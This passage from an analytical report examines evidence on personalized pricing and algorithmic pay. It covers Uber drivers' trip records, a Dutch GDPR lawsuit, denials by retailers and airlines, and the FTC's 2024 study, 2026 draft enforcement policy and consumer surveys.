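Uber calculates its share after deducting insurance and fees it pays to third parties. If it paid a driver $12 from a $25 fare and spent $5 on insurance, it would count $8 (32 percent of the fare) as its share, rather than $13 (52 percent).

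Sherman's records raise doubts about such deductions. One driver made 100 nearly identical trips along a 60-mile route, but the insurance and operating expenses Uber reported ranged from $13.75 to $50 per trip. The day, time and type of service did not explain the variation. Reported expenses were higher when the fare was higher and when the driver's pay was lower.

Sellers concludes that the algorithm "is pricing workers". A simpler explanation is that Uber reports part of the gap between fare and pay as expenses, regardless of what the trip cost the company. If it always reported half the gap as expenses, a trip with a $120 fare and $70 in pay would show $25 in expenses, and one with a $140 fare and $60 in pay would show $40. That would produce the pattern Sherman found no matter who was driving. Because the same driver made all 100 trips, the trips can't show whether Uber would have offered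 someone else a different amount.

### Bonuses and algorithmic wage discrimination

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, interviewed drivers about their experience of this system. Dubal's 2023 article uses "algorithmic wage discrimination" to mean paying workers different hourly amounts for broadly similar work, using changing formulas that draw on data about location, demand or individual behavior. The term covers both dynamic and personalized pay. Dubal objects in part because workers can't predict what an hour of work will earn them, which would remain a problem even if the formula treated every driver alike.

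In *The House Always Wins*, Dubal describes a driver named Domingo who was one trip short of the 96 he needed for a $100 bonus from Uber. In some weeks, his friends received a bonus offer and he did not. Dubal calls this the "gamblification" of work.

The bonus works out to about $1 per trip if Domingo completes all 96, but he gets none of it if he stops at 95. If an ordinary trip pays $12, the 96th is worth $112 to him. This gives him a strong reason to keep driving, even through a long wait. Calacci and colleagues report that members of the Colorado union suspected platforms of deliberately keeping drivers from reaching their targets, but the researchers did not test this.

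Unequal bonus offers are closer to evidence of personalized pay than a platform's average share is, because they show that drivers can receive different terms in the same week, but they don't show why. Domingo's friends could have received better offers because of their driving histories or because of a randomized test like the one Uber seems to have run on drivers in Caldwell and Oehlsen's 2017 data.

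The TUC argues that dynamic pay works by "continually probing what rates workers will accept". It cites the Oxford study as the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the UK. The study found that pay had become more variable, but it did not test whether Uber learns how little each driver will accept.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), a policy memo by Wilneida Negrón, applies the idea to ordinary employers. It describes surveillance pay as the use of detailed monitoring data to set compensation, including through scheduling and payroll software. If such software deducts half an hour for lunch whether or not an employee takes a break, someone who earns $20 an hour and works through lunch loses $10 a day. That can be a serious harm, but it results from a rule applied to everyone, not from the employer's estimate of the lowest pay that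 worker would accept.

Negrón treats algorithmic pay as already established in app-based work. The trip records support this view because software calculates upfront offers. Whether the software uses data about individual drivers is a separate question.

### The claim against Uber in Amsterdam

A lawsuit in the Netherlands may bring some of this into court. *Conductores de Uber de Europa llevan ante la justicia el sistema*, an AFP story in La Nación, reports that WIE International, a Dutch foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, filed a collective action against Uber on 2 September 2026 in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. The claim covers anyone who has completed at least one trip through Uber's driver app since 1 December 2020 in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland or Romania.

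WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an official extract from the summons, sets out three main allegations:

- Uber's software sets drivers' pay and assigns trips without meaningful human involvement, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.
- Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a valid legal basis and did not adequately explain what it infers about them.
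- For more than two years, until November 2023, Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without the required safeguards.

The foundation says the profiling is so intrusive that it amounts to permanent surveillance at work. It wants Uber to stop using drivers' data this way, destroy the data it used for its dynamic pay models and compensate drivers. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

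Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A court could find that Uber broke this rule without finding that it personalizes pay, because software can apply the same formula to every driver with no human involved. The parties may also disagree about how much humans are involved. In an earlier case about drivers' access to their data, a Dutch district court accepted Uber's argument that people took part in its decisions, and the drivers appealed, as their lawyer Anton Ekker explains in Brave New Europe's *The legal battle for Uber drivers’ data rights*.

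In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. IO+'s *Uber beboet met €825 miljoen* (2026) reports that the fine concerned software that dismissed drivers, not how Uber sets their pay.

WIE International hired Oxera, an economics consultancy, to estimate how much dynamic pay has cost drivers. Oxera's preliminary report finds that 66.7 percent of the British drivers in its data lost an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48 percent earned less per hour and lost an average of €7,508 a year. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports that hourly pay for the affected drivers fell by £3.44 in the UK and €7.15 in the Netherlands, after inflation.

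These averages cover only the drivers who lost income, and a slight majority of the Dutch drivers did not. If those drivers' earnings stayed the same, the average loss across all the Dutch drivers would be about €3,600 a year. If they gained as much on average as the others lost, the Dutch drivers would be about €300 a year better off on average. Under the same assumption, the average loss across all the UK drivers would be about £1,780.

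Oxera's findings are also not fully independent of the Oxford study, because both use data from access requests made through Worker Info Exchange or its Dutch affiliate. The claimants and Innsworth Capital, which is funding the case, have a financial interest in high estimates. Innsworth could receive up to 25 percent of the drivers' compensation if they win.

WIE International's *Participation Agreement* with drivers defines lost pay as the difference between what a driver received and what she would have received without dynamic pay. That could measure the harm from the whole system, but it doesn't isolate the effect of personalized pay. If Uber had cut every driver's pay by the same 10 percent, this definition would count the full loss.

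### Records that would show personalized pay

Records of completed trips can make identical offers look personalized. Suppose a platform offers two drivers the same five amounts for similar trips: $8, $10, $12, $14 and $16. One driver accepts them all and averages $12 a trip. The other refuses anything below $12 and averages $14. Their average pay per completed trip differs by $2, although the platform made them the same offers.

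A researcher would therefore need to see the offers that drivers refused, ideally including offers of the same trip to several drivers. Suppose one driver refuses a trip at $12 and the next is offered $15.50. The platform may have estimated that the second driver expects more, or it may raise the offer after every refusal to avoid keeping the passenger waiting.

To separate these explanations, the researcher could look only at second offers and compare drivers who usually accept with drivers who usually refuse, for similar trips, pickup distances and passenger waits. If those who usually accept were consistently offered $1 less, that would be good evidence that their histories, or something closely related to them, affected their pay.

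Someone with access to the platform's software could test for personalized pay more directly by recalculating an offer with another driver's history. If changing only the history lowered the offer, for example from $14 to $12.75, the pay would be personalized. If thousands of swaps made no difference, the formula would not be using that history to set pay.

The same test could check Instacart's statement that it bases shoppers' pay only on features of the job. One of its criteria, expected shopping time, is a feature of the job only if Instacart estimates it for a typical shopper. If Instacart paid in proportion to expected time, and expected a typical shopper to take 40 minutes but a fast one to take 30, the fast shopper would earn less for delivering the same groceries.

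Platforms hold data about individual drivers. In 2020, British drivers who filed a complaint against Uber said they had evidence of secret profiles with categories such as "negative attitude" and "late arrival" (Fortune, 2020). Ekker says the data Uber lists in its guidance to drivers includes performance indicators, ratings and upfront pricing. But a company can store a driver's rating and pay together without using the rating to calculate the pay.

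Drivers who request their data don't always get complete files. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber in France from 2015 to 2019, told Swissinfo in *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* that the company refused his requests or met them only in part.

A log of how the software calculated each offer would connect the data to the pay. Negrón recommends that regulators demand a "decision trail" from employers, showing which data a system used, which rules it applied, what it changed and who approved the changes. For a ride-share company, the log would also need to include the version of the pricing model and the other drivers the software considered for the trip.

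Including those other drivers matters because a company can also personalize earnings through the trips it assigns. Ben Ali says that drivers who rejected too many rides received fewer offers. A researcher could check this by comparing how often two drivers who were equally close to the same well-paid trips received the first offer. A split of 30 to 20 would mean little, because chance alone would produce one at least that uneven about one time in five, but it would be very unlikely to produce a split of 300 to 200.

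## Company statements, patents and the FTC's 2024 study

Volunteers' screenshots and drivers' trip records show what a company charged or paid, but not how its software calculated the amount. Several of the nine companies have publicly described their pricing, and the FTC has already studied firms that sell pricing software.

The companies made their public statements voluntarily and in their own words. The FTC's 2024 orders required a company official to swear to the answers, and the 2026 orders probably do too. Until the 2026 answers arrive, the exact wording of each denial matters, because some of the denials would be true even if the company used personal data to decide who gets a discount.

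### What the retailers rule out

Target said in an October 2026 fact sheet that it "does not use personal information to raise prices for guests" based on their identity, home address or shopping hours, Wenk reports.

Whether a company "raises" a price depends on the price it starts from. Suppose a store wants loyal shoppers to pay $12 for detergent and less loyal ones to pay $10. It can set the price at $10 and add $2 for the loyal shoppers, or set it at $12 and send everyone else a $2 coupon. Each shopper pays the same amount either way, but only the first method raises anyone's price. To know whether the coupon is a real saving, you would need to know what the store would charge without data about its shoppers. ZipRecruiter's personal prices pose the same problem.

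Walmart promised more in a September 2026 letter, in which its chief executive, John Furner, wrote that prices would not depend on a shopper's urgency, income, purchase history or "what we think you could pay". That last phrase is close to the FTC's August 2026 definition of personalized pricing. Furner summarized the promise as "We price the product, not the person" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Walmart rules out personalised pricing, including by its AI assistant*).

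The letter also covers Sparky, Walmart's AI shopping assistant. Walmart said it would not use customer data to hide cheaper options, according to *Walmart vows not to use customer data for personalized pricing* (Compton, 2026). This rules out some steering as well as personal prices, but "hide" could be read narrowly. If an assistant showed a new parent a $45 thermometer first and a $12 one on the third page of results, the cheaper one would still be listed, though few parents would find it.

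Furner also ruled out some dynamic pricing. Fortune's *Walmart CEO says that the retail giant and its AI shopping assistant* (2026) quotes Furner's promise not to charge more on a hot afternoon or when a shopper is in a rush. Walmart is replacing paper price tags with digital ones, which has led people to worry that it will change prices more often. But a digital label shows everyone in the aisle the same price, so a personal price would have to reach the shopper some other way, such as through an app, a coupon or a membership number.

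Walmart's *Pricing*, an undated page on the company's website, describes surveillance pricing as one of several new "capabilities that we do not use". Its examples of personal data are age, gender, race and income. A denial limited to those data would not mean much if, as Shiller estimated, demographics are worth far less to a seller than browsing histories. Furner's letter is stronger because it covers purchase history.

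Taken on its own, Furner's promise about "the price" would still allow Walmart to send a coupon to one shopper and not another. The denials from Uber, Lyft and Instacart also cover base fares or item prices but not promotions. JetBlue has also told reporters that it does not personalize prices.

If these statements are all accurate, much of the remaining uncertainty is about discounts. The FTC's 2024 order defined pricing to include coupons, discounts and "personalized deals". If the 2026 orders use a similar definition, companies must include promotions in their answers.

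### Delta's plan for AI-set fares

Delta has explained its pricing in more detail than the retailers have, largely through remarks by its then president, Glen Hauenstein. At an investor event in November 2024, he said that Delta would have a price available "on that flight, on that time, to you, the individual", according to The Verge's article *Delta’s dynamic AI pricing plan sounds different now*.

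In July 2025, Hauenstein told investors that Delta was working with Fetcherr, an Israeli company that sells AI pricing software to airlines. Delta planned to use the software for 20 percent of its domestic ticket pricing by the end of the year and eventually for all of it. Hauenstein called the early effect on revenue "amazingly favorable".

Senators Ruben Gallego, Richard Blumenthal and Mark Warner wrote to Delta on 21 July. They asked what data would train the system, how many passengers and which routes it would affect, and how Delta would comply with the law, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025). They also repeated former FTC chair Lina Khan's warning that an airline could charge someone more because it knew of a death in the family.

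That example would require personal data, but airlines can get a similar result without it. They can charge a high fare for any ticket bought the day before departure, whether the buyer is a mourner or a business traveler.

Delta (2025) replied on 31 July in a letter from Peter Carter, an executive vice president. Carter wrote that Delta had never used, was not testing and did not plan any fare product that "targets customers with individualized prices based on personal data". The letter describes a process with several steps:

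- Fetcherr's software combines purchase data for each route and flight and forecasts demand.
- It recommends fare changes, which can go up or down.
- Delta's analysts review the recommendations and adjust them.
- Delta files its fares several times a day through ATPCO, a company that distributes airlines' fares, along with public rules about which trips qualify.

Carter also said that Delta gives Fetcherr no personal information and that customers can compare fares without signing in.

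Hauenstein's remark and Carter's denial could both be accurate. According to the letter, the fares a customer can buy depend on factors including how far ahead they book, how long they stay, whether the ticket is refundable and which kind of seat they choose. If an airline set a separate fare for each combination of 60 booking dates, 14 lengths of stay, two refund options and five kinds of seat, it would have 8,400 fares for a flight with perhaps 180 seats. Few passengers would pay the same fare as anyone else on board, but the fares would not be personalized, because two people who asked for the same trip at the same moment would see the same price.

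Delta's reply did not say how many passengers or which routes the system would affect. It described the project as a pilot in "domestic and international test markets" and did not mention the 20 percent target. In a November 2025 letter published by the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025), 24 House members complained that Delta had answered none of the senators' substantive questions. That complaint is too harsh, since Delta had described its data in general terms and said that none of it was personal.

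In their own, more precise questions, they asked how Delta defines "personal data" and whether it individualizes prices using any data at all, "whether 'personal' or not". An airline that counts only names, email addresses and account histories as personal could charge more to people searching on an expensive phone and still say it used no personal data. Signing out would not prevent this, because a website can usually detect a signed-out visitor's type of device and approximate location. The FTC's 2026 definition of personal information includes both, so Delta can't use a narrower one in its answer.

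The House members also contrasted Delta's assurances with a remark by Fetcherr's chief executive that the company was using "all the data we can get our hands on". That could mean data about flights, competitors' fares and total bookings. Even if Delta shares no personal information with Fetcherr, as it says, Fetcherr could get such information elsewhere. But Carter also wrote that Delta's ticket pricing "never takes into account personal data", which would rule out using personal data from any source.

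They also asked whether Delta accepts Fetcherr's recommendations by default. Delta says it has tens of millions of fares on sale at any time. If, to use hypothetical numbers, the software set one million of them and 200 analysts shared the work, each analyst would be responsible for 5,000 fares. They could check unusual fares and set limits, but they could hardly weigh each fare separately. This bears on how much human control there is over Delta's fares, a separate issue from whether the fares are personalized.

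The House members also raised a competition concern. Fetcherr's other clients include WestJet, Virgin Atlantic, Azul and VivaAerobus, and airlines that use the same software might end up coordinating their fares. That could raise prices for every passenger even if the software had no information about any of them.

Wenk's article shows that after the FTC announced its orders in October 2026, Delta sent reporters a version of Carter's statement that denies "individualized offers" instead of "individualized prices". "Offers" is the broader word and could include a discount for one customer. But both versions apply only to a "fare product", which may not include seat upgrades, baggage fees or bonus miles.

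### What patents can show

Dani James (2026) reports in *Walmart CEO addresses dynamic pricing concerns* that some critics doubted Furner's letter because of a patent Walmart owns. They argue that the patent leaves open the possibility of the kind of pricing Furner ruled out.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, in return for publishing how it works. The owner doesn't have to use the invention, and may want the patent to license it, block a competitor or protect an idea that is never developed. A pricing patent is therefore evidence that someone at the company thought of a method and considered it worth the cost of protecting, but not that the company has ever set a price that way.

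Patents can still be weak evidence of use. Suppose that one large retailer in ten personalizes prices. Of those that do, 60 percent own a patent on a way to do it, compared with 30 percent of those that don't. Among 100 retailers, six would have the patent and use personalized prices, while 27 would have the patent and not use them. Finding a patent would raise the chance that a retailer personalizes prices from 10 percent to about 18 percent. (These figures are hypothetical.)

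The lack of a patent is even weaker evidence of how a company sets prices, because the company can keep its method a trade secret. US patent applications also normally stay confidential for 18 months after filing, so a system developed this year might not appear in any public record yet.

Patents also come up in a congressional inquiry into surveillance pricing. On 5 March 2026, James Comer, who chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to the chief executives of Instacart, Uber, Lyft, Expedia and Booking Holdings as part of that inquiry. Instacart, Uber and Lyft later received orders in the FTC's study, but the two large travel-booking companies, Expedia and Booking, did not.

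In a September letter to Ferguson, the House Oversight Committee (2026) said that several of the companies it had approached own patents on technology that tracks customers' behavior, including their demographics and shopping history. It cited as an example a 2023 Business Insider article about Uber's interest in predicting where people will go and what they will order. If Uber expects someone to leave for the airport at 6 a.m., it could send a driver to wait nearby, show the person an advertisement or raise the fare. A patent on tracking covers the data that personalized pricing would need, but the same data could also be used to position drivers or target advertisements.

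The September letter does not describe any replies from the five companies. Comer wrote that the investigation had reinforced the committee's concern that consumers often can't tell whether their data affects a price. He asked the FTC for a briefing by 16 September, including on any open investigations into personalized pricing.

### The FTC's questions to eight suppliers

A company that sells pricing software has to tell potential customers what the software does, so its sales material is often more specific than a patent, though it may exaggerate. The FTC's 2024 study collected such material, along with contracts and technical documents that outsiders can't see.

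The FTC announced the study on 23 July 2024. *FTC orders 8 companies to hand over information on ‘surveillance pricing’ practices* (Grantham-Philips, 2024) lists the eight companies: the financial companies Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, the consulting firms Accenture and McKinsey, and the technology companies Revionics, Bloomreach, Task Software and PROS.

The order covered any product that a company used or marketed to set prices for consumers based on their location, purchases, browsing, demographics "or any other variables". It also covered products that sort consumers into groups or build profiles of them. Under the order, an "individual consumer" could be a business or a household. This wording could include software that sets one price for all the shoppers in a store, so a company that received an order did not necessarily sell tools for personalized pricing. Revionics said at the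 time that it did not recommend prices for specific individuals or use individual consumer data.

The FTC asked each supplier to explain how its products worked, where their data came from and whether consumers had agreed to the use of that data. Each supplier also had to name the ten largest customers for each product, hand over their contracts and describe how it understood each customer to use the product. The FTC requested every study the supplier had of the product's actual or expected effects on prices, sales and consumers. The questions covered the period from July 2021.

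### What the suppliers' documents described

FTC staff (2025) published summaries of their early findings on 17 January 2025. They had reviewed documents from six of the eight suppliers, all except JPMorgan Chase and Task Software, and described three main kinds of tool.

One kind of tool recommends prices. Some of these use total sales of a product, such as eggs, to set prices for a group of stores, while others can produce a quote for a single buyer within milliseconds. The fastest are for businesses that sell to other businesses. A second kind sorts customers into groups or builds individual profiles, which a store can use to decide who receives a promotion. A third kind changes the order in which products appear on a website. Only some of the tools fit the strict definition of personalized pricing.

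The staff gave the example of a pharmacy that sends discount codes for over-the-counter medicine to occasional customers and leaves out regular ones, because the regulars would probably buy the medicine anyway. If the medicine costs $15 and the code takes off $3, the pharmacy's most loyal customers pay 25 percent more than the occasional ones, though it never raised the listed price. (The prices are hypothetical, and so is the pharmacy.)

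Some of the tools recorded how far down a page a visitor scrolled, whether she highlighted a product's name with her mouse and how much of a video she watched. Others could combine purchases, loyalty records and information from data brokers into one profile, tied to an email address or a browser cookie. Companies could also infer things that customers had never told them, such as that someone who sorts products from cheapest to most expensive might be short of money.

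According to a footnote in the summaries, the documents indicated that businesses could target customers by their fondness for coupons, their loyalty or their "willingness to pay". This is the strongest evidence in the summaries that some tools can do what the FTC is now investigating, but the staff did not identify a store that had used a tool this way.

The suppliers had at least 250 clients between them, including grocery chains, clothing stores, car rental companies, credit card issuers and online casinos. The staff did not report how many of these clients bought tools that could target individuals and how many bought software for setting store-wide prices, so the total doesn't measure how common personalized pricing is.

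Several suppliers said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent or their margins by 1 to 4 percent. The suppliers were trying to sell these tools, and some measured the effect across all transactions while others measured it for an average customer. The margin figures are also ambiguous. If a store keeps $25 of every $100 in sales after paying for its goods, a 4 percent increase could mean that it now keeps $26, or $29 if the suppliers meant percentage points. The gains may also come from lower administrative costs or better store-wide prices, so they don't show how much a seller earns from using personal data.

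### The dispute over publishing early

The commission voted 3-2 to release the summaries, three days before Donald Trump took office. Khan, who was still chair, argued that Americans deserve to know how companies use their private data to set prices. The staff added that pricing technology was changing quickly and that publishing early, as scientists do when they share drafts, would let outside researchers respond.

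Khan described the findings more strongly than the staff did. In the FTC's announcement, she said they showed that retailers "frequently use people's personal information to set targeted, tailored prices". The staff's document mostly describes what a retailer "could" do with the tools. It presents its examples as hypothetical, and the law firm BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) noted that it discusses no real ones.

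The FTC said it gave no real cases because it must protect confidential business information. That duty explains why the staff named no clients, but it only partly explains the lack of real cases. The law allows the FTC to publish anonymous findings, so the staff could have reported that "one grocery chain" gave smaller discounts to loyal shoppers if the documents had shown it. The staff had been working for less than six months and may not have known whether any company did this.

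Ferguson made much the same criticism in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined. He wrote that hypothetical examples were no substitute for "robust factual findings" and that publishing such examples could damage trust in the FTC's studies. Companies might cooperate less, he argued, if they feared the agency would release harmful information before they had finished responding. Ferguson accused the majority of rushing to meet "a nakedly political deadline" and said the staff should complete their work and issue a final report.

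That report never appeared. Ferguson became chair on 20 January 2025. Within days, the FTC stopped accepting public comments on surveillance pricing, which it had planned to take until 17 April, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025). The FTC had invited accounts from shoppers, businesses and workers, so closing the comments cut off a source of information beyond the eight suppliers. Smalley reported that Ferguson later announced that the study was over and said the FTC would not release its full findings.

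The FTC now calls its 2024 approach mistaken and says it closed the study because the agency had questioned "middlemen" instead of the companies that set prices. Ferguson had voted for that approach. In a July 2024 statement quoted by the National Law Review, he wrote that Congress and the public should know "whether and how consumers' private data may be used to affect their pocketbooks". The January 2025 dissent objected to publishing early but did not criticize the choice of companies.

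### Whether the FTC "learned nothing"

The published summaries offer a partial test of the FTC's claim that it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the 2024 study.

| Question | What the January 2025 summaries report |
|---|---|
| What can the tools do? | Recommend prices, target promotions and reorder search results |
| What data can they use? | Anything from store-wide sales to one visitor's mouse movements |
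| Who buys them? | At least 250 unnamed clients in many industries |
| What gains do suppliers claim? | Revenue up 2 to 5 percent, margins up 1 to 4 percent |
| What did a client charge any particular shopper? | No cases |

The claim is true of the summaries if a "pricing decision" means a price that a real store chose for a real customer. They contain no example of one, and the staff acknowledged that their work on how the tools affect prices was still under way. But the study did describe what the tools do, what data they can use and which industries buy them. The FTC's 2026 questions about device data, browsing and inferences cover many of the same topics.

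The summaries cover only part of the study. They leave out two suppliers and everything the FTC received after December 2024. The FTC had also demanded that the suppliers describe how their largest customers used each product and provide their studies of its effects on prices. If the suppliers complied, the agency probably has some second-hand information about real pricing decisions. Outsiders can't check, because the FTC has not released those documents.

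The staff found that businesses that bought the tools often supplied their own customer data, which supports the decision to question retailers and airlines directly. A software supplier may know that its product can accept a shopper's purchase history without knowing whether a particular store provided it. The store would know that, and whether it followed the software's recommendation.

A company that buys pricing software may know little about how it works. Delta can tell the FTC what data it sends to Fetcherr and which fares it files, but Fetcherr can better explain how its model turns the data into fares. In its 2026 orders, the FTC asks the nine companies to describe each step of their pricing systems, and some may have to get part of that description from a supplier.

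## Consumers' expectations and the FTC's legal case

Congress has not banned personalized pricing. If the companies' answers show that one of them does it, the FTC would still have to argue that the company acted unfairly or deceptively, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. On 19 August 2026, the agency published a proposed policy statement explaining when it thinks an undisclosed personalized price is likely to violate Section 5. Its argument depends on what customers expect. Ferguson said in the FTC's announcement that when people see a listed price, they expect everyone else to see the same one.

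### When a price is deceptive

Under the FTC's three-part test, a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers, if those customers are interpreting it reasonably, and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they decide to buy. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

The FTC's case is simplest when a company has made a false promise. Walmart's chief executive has said that the company prices "the product, not the person". If Walmart then used purchase histories to charge some shoppers more, the FTC could cite that promise and would need little evidence about shopping customs.

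A promise can also mislead while being literally true. In a footnote to its draft, the FTC quotes a 1950 court decision, which said that "to tell less than the whole truth is a well-known method of deception". Target says it does not use personal information to "raise" prices. That could be true and still mislead shoppers if they take it to mean their data has no effect on what they pay.

Deception is harder to prove when a company misleads customers by saying nothing. One of the FTC's examples is a grocery chain that charges a delivery customer more for milk because its data shows that several children live in her household. Suppose the chain would charge everyone $4.00 if it set a single price, but charges this family $4.60. The listing gives only the price, and the family does pay $4.60. But the parents assume their neighbors pay $4.60 too, which is reasonable because grocery stores have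 usually charged everyone the same price at the same place and time. The omission is material because parents who knew about the surcharge could buy milk somewhere else.

In another example, a ride-share company charges a rider $23 instead of $20 because she has no competitor's app on her phone. Riders know that fares change, and the FTC accepts that they vary with local supply and demand and other features of the trip. The agency would have to show that riders who expect to pay more in a storm do not also expect to pay more for having only one app. They probably don't, but the evidence for this is weaker than it is for groceries, where customers think everyone pays the same price. Materiality is easier to show, since the rider could install the other app and compare fares within minutes.

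The FTC's draft is broader than the definition in its announcement, which covers only estimates of what a customer is willing to spend. The draft also mentions estimates of whether someone is likely to comparison shop, and it calls for disclosure wherever people reasonably expect that prices "will not vary based on their personal data". Under that wording, a ride-share company might have to disclose a $3 surcharge for riders who often keep drivers waiting, even if the surcharge only recovers a cost.

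A company can also mislead customers about why they are getting a particular price. The FTC describes shoppers who think they are getting a discount for past purchases when they are paying more because of their income. In a 1965 case against Colgate-Palmolive, which the draft cites, the Supreme Court observed that a seller deceives customers by falsely presenting an ordinary price as a special reduction, even if the product is worth what they pay. That principle doesn't depend on personal data, so it could also apply to misleading crossed-out fares on a ride-share app.

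### When a hidden price is unfair

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause people substantial harm, they can't reasonably avoid that harm, and the benefits to them or to competition don't outweigh it.

If the family buys two cartons of milk a week, the 60-cent surcharge costs it $62.40 a year. The FTC has long treated a small harm to many people as substantial, and 100,000 such families would together pay an extra $6.24 million a year. They can't reasonably avoid a surcharge they don't know about. The FTC adds that customers may need a way to correct wrong information or stop a company from collecting it. If the chain's records wrongly listed three children at a childless customer's address, she would pay the surcharge with no way to discover the error.

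The benefits are harder to weigh. Suppose the same data leads the chain to charge childless households $3.80, and there are four of them for every family with children. If each childless household buys one carton a week, the four save 80 cents in total. The family pays $1.20 more for its two cartons, so customers as a group lose 40 cents. If the family bought only one carton, it would pay 60 cents more, and customers as a group would gain 20 cents. A court that looked only at the prices could reach opposite conclusions depending on how many cartons each household buys.

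The FTC tries to avoid this problem by objecting to the concealment, arguing that any benefits of personalized pricing may be possible without it. The chain could charge $4.60 and $3.80 and tell everyone how it set those prices. This argument is convincing as long as families can't pass for childless households. If families responded to the notice by opening new accounts to get the $3.80 price, the chain might have to raise that price, which would mean that part of the benefit had depended on secrecy.

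The FTC concedes that the effects on consumers are "unclear" and that the extent of personalized pricing "is not well understood". It cites several of the studies discussed above, including those by Dubé and Misra, Buchholz and colleagues, and Rhodes and Zhou, and concludes that the practice probably raises profits and helps some customers while hurting others. It adds that consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated. That is a reasonable summary of the theory for a seller with little competition, but it fits the ZipRecruiter results less well, because using more data there did not always increase customers' losses.

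NetChoice, a technology trade group, has asked the FTC to withdraw the draft, arguing that the agency lacks evidence of "a widespread problem warranting economy-wide enforcement policy", as MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026) reports. The FTC's concessions support NetChoice's claim about the evidence. But the legal tests do not require a practice to be common, so the agency could still bring a case against a single company.

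### What sellers would have to disclose

When customers reasonably expect everyone to be offered the same price, the FTC wants a seller to disclose clearly that the price is personalized, on what basis, and with what types of data. Telling a shopper only that her price is "specially selected" would probably mislead her. The phrase comes from a 1937 Supreme Court case about a publisher that falsely told customers it had specially selected them to receive free books.

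The FTC also describes a notice that would probably be enough if it were accurate and complete. The seller would explain that it based the price on the customer's willingness to pay, which it estimated from her previous purchases at the same store through the same account. In the milk example, the grocery chain would have to tell parents that the number of children in their home affects the price. Few chains would want to disclose that, so the disclosure rule might discourage some personalized prices that the FTC has no power to ban.

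To support its approach, the FTC points to markets where personalized prices are normal. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that charges someone more because of their credit report must notify them. Many states require insurers to explain similar decisions. These laws show that notices are workable and can help people find errors. But legislators wrote those duties into specific laws, while the FTC is deriving a similar duty from a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

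Under the draft, a company may also violate Section 5 if it collects or uses personal data for pricing without adequate disclosure or consent, or if it doesn't check whether people consented to that use. The ride-share company in the FTC's example could therefore violate Section 5 by looking at which apps are on the rider's phone, as well as by raising her fare.

In a footnote, the FTC declines to say whether a personalized price can be unfair even when the seller fully discloses it. In another of the FTC's examples, a ride-share company charges more for a trip to a medical facility because its data suggests that the rider has a life-threatening emergency. Even if the app explained the higher fare, a rider with chest pains might not reasonably be able to avoid it, because they can't spend ten minutes comparing prices. The privacy organization EPIC and several consumer groups have urged the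 FTC to treat surveillance pricing as an unfair practice.

Public comments on the draft were due by 25 September 2026. The FTC originally set a deadline of 18 September, the date in Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026). On 3 September it extended the period by a week, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). As of early December, the FTC does not seem to have adopted a final version.

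A policy statement would describe how the FTC plans to enforce the law, but it would not create a new legal duty or bind the agency, companies or the courts. The FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company violated an existing statute or rule. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) warns businesses that although the FTC can't ban personalized pricing, it "can still call [it] deceptive".

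### What the surveys asked

To show that failing to disclose personalized pricing is deceptive, the FTC needs to know what people believe about the prices they see. Most surveys on personalized pricing instead ask what people think companies should do.

Consumer Reports (2025) surveyed 2,240 American adults in September 2025, before the results of the Instacart price tests came out, but asked only the 386 who had used Instacart in the past year about charging people different prices. Of these, 72 percent chose "Instacart should not charge different users different prices for any reason". Another 14 percent accepted prices based on purchase history, and 12 percent accepted prices based on demographic information such as age, income, race or where someone lives. With 386 people, the margin of error is at least 4 or 5 percentage points.

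By coincidence, 72 percent also said they would prefer prices to stay the same after they put items in their cart. They were answering a separate question about prices that change with demand, and the question would apply even if every customer saw the same price change.

In April 2026, Consumer Reports told 2,183 adults that ride-share apps sometimes offer different discounts for similar trips, then asked which practices were acceptable (*American Experiences Survey*, 2026). People could choose more than one.

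| Basis for different discounts | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| The customer's habits, such as how often they use the service | 52% |
| Other loyalty programs, such as an airline's or hotel's | 45% |
| Whether the customer is a local resident or a visitor | 27% |
| Destination, such as an expensive hotel or a motel | 16% |
| Whether the card on file is a business or personal card | 11% |
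| Other personal data, such as gender, income or type of device | 9% |

Only 18 percent said companies should never give customers different discounts, compared with 72 percent of Instacart users who rejected different prices. Acceptance of using customers' past behavior was also much higher for discounts, at 52 percent, than for prices, at 14 percent.

The two surveys covered different services and different groups. More than half of the adults in the April survey had not taken a ride through such an app in the past year. But the wording probably explains much of the gap, because the first question was about what customers are charged and the second was about discounts. As in the detergent example, a surcharge for some shoppers and a discount for the rest can produce the same prices. If people reject the surcharge but accept the discount, a survey must specify the starting price to establish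 whether they object to personalized pricing.

Other polls find broad opposition. Ipsos' *People are not fans of dynamic pricing* reports that 78 percent of Americans think every buyer should pay the same price, and about 60 percent think prices should be the same no matter when someone buys. In a poll by Groundwork Collaborative and Data for Progress, nearly 80 percent of voters called it unfair for companies to set prices using personal data (Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes*, 2026). A survey for the grocery workers' union found that 68 percent worried the practice would raise prices and 5 percent believed it would lower them, according to Gizmodo's *Majority of Americans Support Ban on Surveillance Pricing and Electronic Shelf Labels*.

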